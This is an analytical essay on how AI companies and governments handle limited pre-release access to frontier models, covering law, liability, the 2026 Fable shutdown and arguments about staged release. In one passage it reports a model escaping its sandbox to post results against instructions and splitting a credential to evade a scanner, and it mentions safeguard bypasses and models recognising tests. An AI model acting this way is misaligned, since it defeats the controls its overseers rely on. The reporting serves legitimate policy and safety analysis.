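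OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how much discretion SB 53 leaves large developers. OpenAI gave the model to vetted users for security work, which looks like deployment, and promised a system card later. The results it published at launch may have been enough to comply with the law. If they weren't, compliance depends on whether the model was a substantially modified version of GPT-5.6 Sol. SB 53 lets each large developer describe in its own framework how it decides that.

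Some duties apply before any deployment. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview without permission apparently caused no such harm, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report it.

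The governor signed New York's version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" as California's law does, with the same exclusion, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, so even a prototype that nobody outside the company has seen can trigger that duty.

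New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for breaking its own safety framework. These fines give the published commitments more force, although a company can still write a framework vague enough to be hard to break. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. A similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

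### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts research, testing and development done before a company places an AI system or model on the market or puts it into service. Placing it on the market means first supplying it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Releasing a free chatbot to people on a waitlist would normally meet this definition. A closed technical test might not, since the European Commission's general guide to product rules doesn't count handing over pre-production units for testing as placing them on the market.

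The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", so a company can't avoid the Act by calling a public trial a test. For high-risk uses such as hiring or credit scoring, the Act has a separate process in which the company submits a testing plan to the national authority. The test can last six months and may be extended once for another six. Participants must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A firm testing a hiring tool would presumably need the job applicants' consent, which protects people who would never see a warning given to the employer. The police can test without consent in some cases, if the test doesn't harm the people involved.

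Companies can also test in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme that each member state has to provide. If they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, they won't be fined under the Act, but they remain liable for damage to third parties. Companies are also liable for damage caused by real-world tests outside a sandbox.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them started a year later. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

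### China

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms.

Baidu, a Chinese search company, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 for people with an invitation code, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. The invitation-only stage came almost entirely before the exemption existed, so it doesn't show how regulators would apply the exemption. The rules don't define "the public" or set a threshold for the number of users. A tool for a company's own engineers is clearly exempt, but a chatbot with a million invited users might well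 be covered.

### Liability when someone gets hurt

Most of these laws punish companies for failing to publish or report something and do little for people injured by prototypes. New York's act gives injured people no right to sue over a violation, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

In the United States, selling something "as is" usually removes the implied warranties, the unwritten promises that goods are of decent quality, so a tester who sued because a prototype was useless would probably lose. The disclaimer protects the seller much less if somebody gets hurt, because sellers of new products generally can't disclaim liability for physical injuries caused by a defect, and a third party never agreed to the terms. It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as a product.

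In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google when it wouldn't release their chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling on those claims.

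The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied causing his death and relied partly on its terms of use, under which people use ChatGPT at their own risk. Both lawsuits concern official products. If an "as is" clause can't protect a company from liability for those products, a "beta" label is unlikely to protect it either, though a court might consider how the label affected what users expected.

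A warning did help OpenAI against a third party in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the claim as fact. But unlike defamation, most other harms to third parties don't depend on what a reader believes.

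The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a link in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The company can't exclude this liability by contract. According to the preamble, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

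A company can defend itself by showing that it never placed the product on the market. This defense covers a prototype that stayed in the laboratory, but a free beta can still count as a commercial supply. Calling a product unfinished may somewhat affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, because courts consider how the company presented the product.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property that people use only professionally, and any data that they use professionally, even if they also use it privately. A person might have a claim if a browser agent deleted their private emails. Someone who got an offensive answer, or a business that lost its commercial records, would have to rely on other law.

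### The executive order of June 2026

The US federal government has done more to shape limited releases than either state law. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, describes the order as a response to programs like OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave cyber defenders access to a model before its public release.

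*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners". The government would therefore get access before the limited release, not just before the general one. Developers and the government would choose the partners together, whereas Anthropic had picked the first Glasswing partners itself. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

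The order explicitly doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. Just Security pointed out on 8 June that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create one lawfully. On 12 June, the administration used a power it already had.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, in a letter quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order took effect immediately and applied inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it shut both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent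 it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and its foreign employees lost access too.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. The fear was that attackers could do the same, though the government disclosed no specific threat. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after spending hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

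Anthropic replied that the method had produced only routine defensive work. It repeated the tests and found that weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. If they were right, the order did very little to hinder attackers. The government could still reasonably have worried that one bypass meant there were others, since only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos.

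The case for suspending Mythos 5 is weaker. Its users were partners Anthropic had vetted for defensive work, and they already had the model without the cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. The order restricted access by nationality regardless of this vetting. It therefore cut off foreign engineers at approved American companies and, in practice, everyone else at those companies.

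The legal basis was also doubtful. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, even inside the country. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's blog series on executive power calls these rules a strained fit. The Commerce Department had held that potential access alone isn't a release of technology, and a chatbot's future answers don't exist yet. In May 2025, the department had also rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

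On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 was to remain available only to approved US organisations, though Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

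Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June, although it wouldn't bind the government.

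### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing by another name

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", but considered it the best way to reach wider access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

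OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 to the public, but the government's doubts led to a limited release. Until the broad launch, users had to be vetted to use the model at all, not just to use it with lighter safeguards.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become involuntary preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion, arguing that OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional after the government had taken Anthropic's models offline. This is persuasive, although OpenAI never said that it had agreed under threat.

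Some critics also suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk in March. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously alarmed officials and called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". The dispute may have made the government harsher with Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why officials then held back a competitor's model. That suggests they were also worried about hacking.

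### A framework the public can't read

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies that met at the White House agreed to it, but that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily and doesn't restrict open models after their release. A developer can therefore release a model to everyone at once if it publishes the weights, but faces pressure to start with a small group if it keeps them private.

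In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether companies may share models with other governments. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued over the records, and the administration agreed in September to settle part of the lawsuit. But in early November it declined to give the group key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

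Secrecy matters more in the regulation of limited releases than in most regulation, because early access is valuable in itself. In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines the government approving one political party but not the other as a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under secret rules the excluded party might never find out.

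Few of these critics oppose government review itself. De Mooy (2026) accepts it in principle in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* and wants public thresholds, like the key lengths that long determined which encryption products needed an export licence. The tests themselves could stay classified. Anthropic also wants rules in law that apply equally to all frontier developers.

The Atlantic Council proposes the most detailed limits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, would evaluate models, and the department's export office could restrict a model only after the center issued a written finding. An emergency order against a product already in public use would require evidence of broad, ongoing harm. The government would have to send the order to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government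 renewed it with new evidence. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. This worry is realistic, since the Fable episode began with a fault that a partner's researchers had found.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a separate voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with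 signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord leaves the companies to write their own rules for prototypes, though an auditor could check whether they follow them.

Congress may replace some of this with a statute. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill to expand safety incident reporting. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to go further and give the government legal authority to stop companies from deploying models that pose catastrophic risks.

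## The arguments for and against a lower bar for limited groups

People disagree about how much a company gains by giving a small group a product it would not give everyone, and about who bears the consequences if something goes wrong. Few think a company should withhold a product until it is perfect, or that a prototype needs no standards.

### Learning from real use

OpenAI is the best-known defender of iterative deployment. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so the company wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Deploying weaker versions first would mean fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".

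In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the policy in April, writing that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time. This argument supports a gradual general release more than a small closed one, because society can't adapt to a product that almost nobody has used, even though a company can learn about faults from 1,000 testers.

Altman now calls OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but he credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. A precaution can be sensible even if the feared harm never happens, and watching a partial release was one of the few ways to find out whether the worry was justified. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had released the full model only after it saw no significant misuse of the smaller versions.

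Better evidence for the policy comes from a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a task in which the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the task's public instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and posted its results on GitHub. In another task, it split a login credential in two so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it.

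OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single ones, and then restored limited access. Williams and colleagues write that ordinary tests miss such behaviour partly because they cover too few situations and don't resemble real use, and because models can generally recognise them as tests.

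But the users in this case were OpenAI's own employees, so the episode shows that real use is valuable, but not that a company needs outsiders. Outsiders probably add most when a product's users are unlike the people who build it. Employees are good substitutes for other programmers, but much worse ones for a lonely teenager or a patient who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together.

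Altman also promised to err on the side of caution when risks are uncertain and to relax constraints as evidence comes in. A lower bar for prototypes reverses this order, because it loosens constraints when a model is new and the company knows least about it. The lower bar is therefore justified only if having few users reduces the risk enough to make up for this uncertainty.

OpenAI also has a financial interest in deploying early. When it launched GPT-3 in 2020, it said one reason was to earn money that would help pay for research and safety work. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treats the 2026 principles as partly a justification of the company's business decisions. OpenAI's argument for early deployment may still be correct, but its accounts of how its own deployments have been useful are not neutral evidence.

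### Whether good testing makes staged release unnecessary

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, doubted in 2024 that staged release was worth much. In *Staged release*, Stein-Perlman (2024) noted that the term had become vague since GPT-2. It could mean releasing a weaker version first, letting in only a few users at first, or switching off some features, such as the option to train the model further.

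He argued that if a company did everything else well, "staged release seems superfluous". It would have to do four things:

- run tests that succeed in bringing out any dangerous abilities
- leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimate them
- make the model resistant to attempts to get around its safeguards
- monitor what users ask and what data they use for further training

Stein-Perlman also thought that most new models were only slightly better than those already available, so he saw little need to make the step smoother. However, he had the impression that no company did everything else very well yet. He tentatively proposed that companies first release their most advanced models without further training or powerful scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Alternatively, they could give fuller access to trusted users, or to a group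 of other users small enough to monitor closely, and then monitor that group.

One commenter agreed that a company doesn't need a staged release for a model that does little more than its predecessors and has no weaknesses that wider testing would reveal. But the commenter thought it was also crucial whether the company publishes the weights. A staged release implies waiting before publishing them, and the commenter especially wanted to demand that wait from companies that did little testing or red-teaming.

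Another commenter objected that a company would find it hard to withhold scaffolding because users normally build their own. Others replied that the company may have better scaffolding that it can keep private, and that usage limits, monitoring and terms of service can prevent some kinds of scaffolding.

The argument about small steps is now much less convincing. Stein-Perlman expected staged release to matter more once modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse, and two years later Mythos Preview was finding serious flaws in every major operating system. His main argument still holds, though, because it depends on how good a company's other protections are. It implies that the companies worst at testing need a limited release most, but they are probably also the worst at monitoring one.

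He was writing about the misuse of models that run on a company's own servers. A company could have perfect safeguards against misuse and still not know whether its chatbot gives bad advice about divorce. His proposal also differs from Google's 2022 plan because he wanted to keep features from the public until the company had checked them, and did not suggest accepting worse behaviour from a prototype.

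### Time for defenders

The main argument for lifting safeguards is that it gives defenders a head start. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the changing institutional economics of bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected similar hacking abilities to spread within six to eighteen months.

Project Glasswing has found many software flaws that need repair. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. If the rest are similar, the model has found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, besides those in the partners' own systems.

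An online essay, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, argues that other developers should follow a similar process. One reason it gives is that the limited release warned people about a jump in hacking ability before the public could use the model. A company could publish such a warning without giving anyone access, but people might be less likely to believe it.

The best reply is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. The Internet Governance Project argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from discovering vulnerabilities to repairing them. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who may receive more reports than they can handle. After they publish a fix, every user still has to install it, and attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. A hospital that updates its computers once a year may therefore be in more danger until it installs the fix.

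Anthropic has partly accepted this, and plans to shift its support from finding vulnerabilities towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Its argument for a head start is still convincing if similar models are on the way. But the argument applies only to tools that defenders need, so it can't justify releasing a chatbot that makes things up.

### A separate place for unfinished products

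Google's 2022 plan suggests another argument for a lower bar. Under pressure to respond to ChatGPT, the company's leaders could have weakened the tests for every product. A separate way to release prototypes could let engineers get feedback and executives show progress while the tests for official products stayed strict.

A lower bar for limited groups makes sense as a way to manage pressure inside a company, but it didn't work very well at Google. Within a month of the plan becoming public, slides set a lower bar for services that were not obviously prototypes.

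A company can also keep strict standards without a separate outlet for prototypes. In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety standards, and accepted that its new requirements slowed releases. However, it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. Google had no rival to ChatGPT to sell in December 2022, so refusing to release anything would have hurt it much more. A company in Google's position probably has the strongest argument for a separate outlet, but it is also the most likely to misuse one.

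### What happens if careful companies wait

A careful company that withholds everything may leave the market to careless ones. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it no longer promises to pause unilaterally. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it also warns that others could release models as capable as Mythos without safeguards against misuse.

Google's early experience gives the argument some support, since its refusal to release LaMDA did not keep such chatbots from the public for long.

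More recently, OpenAI described the disadvantage of waiting. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, the company said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals have comparable standards, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a real competitive cost.

However, every company can make this argument, and each tends to count itself among the careful ones. The argument also supports releasing a product, but not necessarily one that falls below the company's own standard. If a rival's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, releasing a second chatbot with the same fault doesn't make anyone safer.

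How far a pause sets a company back also varies a great deal. OpenAI paused in September and still released a new flagship model in November, so a delay of weeks didn't drive it out of the market. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI favors shared standards, which it argues would let progress continue without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. If governments or companies enforced such standards, the argument about careless rivals would be much weaker.

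### When the exception becomes the norm

Competition can also turn a small exception into normal practice. Suppose one company offers an experimental model before finishing its safety report, while its rival spends three more months on testing. Customers start moving to the experimental model. The rival then offers its own experimental model, and soon the two companies compete mostly through previews. Both may keep strict rules for official products, but those rules now apply mainly to older models.

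Something like this happened at Google, which labeled Bard, and later Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental. Each decision was easier to defend because a similar one had come before it.

But standards haven't fallen everywhere. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lifted safeguards for vetted users, but the versions they released to the public blocked dangerous requests more often than earlier models had. The companies feared being blamed for a serious cyberattack, and the US government was watching them closely. A missing safety report or a somewhat less accurate chatbot attracts much less attention, so standards for quality and paperwork are more likely to fall than safeguards against hacking or biological weapons.

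### Whether early releases speed up the race

ChatGPT shows how an early release can speed up an industry. OpenAI launched it as a free research preview, which Altman now calls a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal. Google declared a code red within weeks. The preview was open to everyone rather than a limited group, but a cap on users would not have hidden the chatbot's abilities from Google.

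Closed releases can have a similar effect. GPT-2 prompted attempts to reproduce it while OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions, and the publicity around GPT-3 probably encouraged others to build similar models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, only its partners could use it, but rivals still learned what such a model could do.

OpenAI replies that gradual releases give people and governments time to adjust, while secrecy would lead to a larger shock later. This is plausible if AI would have advanced at about the same speed anyway. But if each release also makes the next model arrive sooner, people have less time than the gradual steps suggest. Releases probably both help people adjust and speed up development, and nobody has measured the net effect well.

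Limiting outside releases may also slow the race less than it would have in 2022, because companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on development. Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and that in future it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

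Altman had also supported slower development in September, but the leading companies kept releasing advanced models, as the Washington Post noted in a report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This suggests that a general wish to slow down has a limited effect on any particular release. Continuing to release models isn't necessarily hypocritical, since Altman had said that pacing did not mean stopping.

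### Companies judging their own experiments

In most limited releases, the company that built the model also chooses the testers, reads the results and decides whether to continue. It profits from continuing, while other people may bear much of the harm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he cited 80 incidents.

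A company can also limit a release for several reasons at once. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* gives two reasons for restricting Mythos Preview: the danger of releasing it and a shortage of computing power. Both are legitimate, but if access widens later, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the model has become safer or the company has more chips.

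Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three ways to decide who may use which models. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody independent verifies their decisions. Legal thresholds set by regulators have more authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies each model's level of access by checking published tests and the developer's evidence of safety.

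Companies can reply that they know their own systems best, and that a pilot with a thousand users would end before a regulator had reviewed the application. These are good reasons not to require approval for every small experiment, but weaker reasons to let a company decide alone whether to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

Outside control over a limited release is not necessarily more accountable than company control. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that when the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, about 20 customers got access, and OpenAI did not name them. The public could not check the government's choices any better than it could have checked OpenAI's.

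### Other ways to learn the same things

Critics can also argue that a company should not expose outsiders to a fault it could have found without a release. Companies have several other ways to find faults, and these tend to find different kinds.

| Method | Finds well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paid red-teaming | Misuse and hidden hostile instructions | Ordinary people's mistakes |
| Use by employees | Faults in programming, research and long tasks | Problems of users unlike the staff |
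| Replaying old conversations | How often known faults will recur | New uses and unfamiliar tools |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Gaps in its tests, training and monitoring | How the public will use the product |
| A limited release | How new users behave | Rare harms and adaptive attackers |

Paid red-teaming has a clear ethical advantage because the people looking for the danger know what they are doing and get paid for it. In the Chrome pilot, simulated attacks produced most of the published evidence. A company that mainly wants to know whether a browser agent obeys hidden instructions can learn a lot before it gives the agent access to anyone's real email.

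OpenAI began using evaluators inside the company on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations involved. They can see some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

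Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators can still examine things that testers limited to the chat interface cannot see. Their first assessments focus on training and internal use, so OpenAI will not learn from them how a 70-year-old uses ChatGPT to manage a pension.

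A company can therefore replace outside testers for some purposes but not all. It has a good case for a limited release once cheaper and safer methods no longer reveal many problems, and a poor one if it hasn't tried them. Google, for example, did not need the public to discover that Bard was unreliable, because its employees had already found dangerous faults.

### Danger before anyone outside has access

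METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argued in January 2025 that companies and regulators pay too much attention to the moment of release. Crash tests work for cars because most of the danger begins when people start driving them, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three ways a powerful model can harm the public earlier. Somebody can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or it can pursue goals its developers did not intend.

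Theft is a particular problem because someone can steal the weights as long as the company has them, even if it stops using the model. METR wants companies to forecast and test abilities earlier, secure the weights, monitor internal use and tell the public how they manage these risks. It still thinks tests before release are necessary.

The Hugging Face breach, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing, supported METR's argument. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the breach to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

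OpenAI now largely agrees. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman said the older safety frameworks focused mainly on deploying finished models. OpenAI has started writing a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before training runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable.

METR's point makes it harder to treat employees as a harmless alternative to outside testers. An internal trial is usually safer for a chatbot that only produces text, but an agent that can write exploits can put people outside the company at risk as soon as the first limited group, the company's own staff, switches it on. That isn't a reason to let outsiders in earlier, since more users and accounts add further risks.

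METR also objects that secret development puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent. A limited release at least tells the public that a model exists, but a company could do that without giving anybody access, as Anthropic did when it reported on Model 2.

### Who gets early access

A limited release can reduce harm overall and still treat people unfairly, a problem Hugging Face researcher Irene Solaiman discusses in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Restricting access makes misuse easier to control, but it leaves the important decisions to a few rich companies instead of spreading power as open access does. Those companies are mostly in Western countries, while people all over the world use their systems.

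How fairly a company selects testers also affects what it learns. Solaiman argues that a system developed with fewer perspectives is more likely to work badly for some groups. If all the testers are American subscribers who can afford an expensive plan, they may never notice that a product misunderstands Indian English or assumes a fast internet connection.

When a model has dangerous abilities, a company has to choose its users deliberately rather than at random. Differential access means deciding who gets access, and how much, so that the model helps defenders more than attackers. It favours organisations that can use the model securely and that many others depend on. By this standard, Apple and the Linux Foundation were sensible partners for Glasswing.

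It's less clear that Anthropic included enough of the organisations that met this standard. Daniel Stenberg maintains cURL, a free program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data. According to Liverton Security's *Project Glasswing and cybersecurity*, he was not in the first group and said it left out many projects that are real foundations of the internet. Tech Jack Solutions complained that Anthropic had published neither its membership criteria nor a way to apply, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the selection was fair.

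Anthropic has since dealt with part of this criticism by accepting applications and publishing what it looks for in applicants. It also used the model to scan open-source projects, so a project didn't have to be a partner to benefit. For most small projects, these scans matter more than membership, as long as someone helps them fix what the scans find.

Early access also has commercial value. Glasswing's large partners could secure their own products and learn to work with the model months before smaller competitors, with Anthropic covering part of the cost. Companies outside the programme have to compete with these partners but can't buy the model. The research firm Forrester argues that Mythos made many security companies heavily dependent on Anthropic, at least until another developer has a comparable model.

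When the government restricted GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that such a process would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," Altman wrote, as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

But OpenAI also picks customers when it limits its most permissive cybersecurity models to approved organisations. For a small security firm that gets turned away, the effect is much the same as being excluded by a government. The important difference is that the firm can try another AI company, whereas a government can block its access to all of them.

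The organizations left most exposed often don't compete with the companies that get early access. A small water utility with old software and one technician, for example, is unlikely to meet the requirements for a hacking model, couldn't use one well, and may take months to install a patch. When attackers get similar abilities, the utility will be an easier target than the companies that had early access.

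Giving everyone the same model would not help the utility, because attackers would get it too. A fairer scheme would put much of its effort into getting repairs and expert help to those who can't have the model. The companies' security products and partnerships are a start, but they mostly reach organisations that can pay.

### The Sora protest

Fairness also includes what a company owes its testers. In 2024, OpenAI gave red-teamers and a group of artists early access to Sora, its video generator. On 26 November, some of the artists put a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone use their access to make videos. OpenAI suspended access after about three hours.

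In an open letter, the protesters wrote that hundreds of artists were testing Sora and giving feedback without pay for OpenAI, a company worth $150 billion, and that a few would get their films shown through a competition. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. They believed the company was using them to persuade the public that Sora was good for artists, but said they did not oppose AI as a tool for art.

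OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that the artists did not have to use the tool or give feedback. It pointed out that they had free access and said it would continue to support artists with grants and events. It released Sora to paying customers less than two weeks later.

OpenAI's reply is reasonable up to a point. Many people enjoy trying new products, and the subscribers in Anthropic's Chrome pilot were paying for the plan that gave them access. But a company that relies on people's professional skill and expects regular work from them should pay them, as it would pay red-teamers. The two sides disagreed about whether the artists were trying out a product or doing this kind of work.

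OpenAI's rule about approving videos seems harder to defend than the lack of pay. OpenAI had a reason to check for harmful videos from an unfinished model, but the rule also let it choose what the public saw. When Microsoft tested Bing Chat, the faults became impossible to ignore because journalists were free to publish what they found. A company that controls what its testers share may get better publicity but learn less about its product's faults.

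The artists also created a risk for others by opening an unfinished video generator to strangers. The access lasted only a few hours and seems to have caused little harm. But the leak shows that testers OpenAI had selected could still choose to share their access because they felt badly treated. Treating testers decently therefore also makes leaks a little less likely.

### Facts and values

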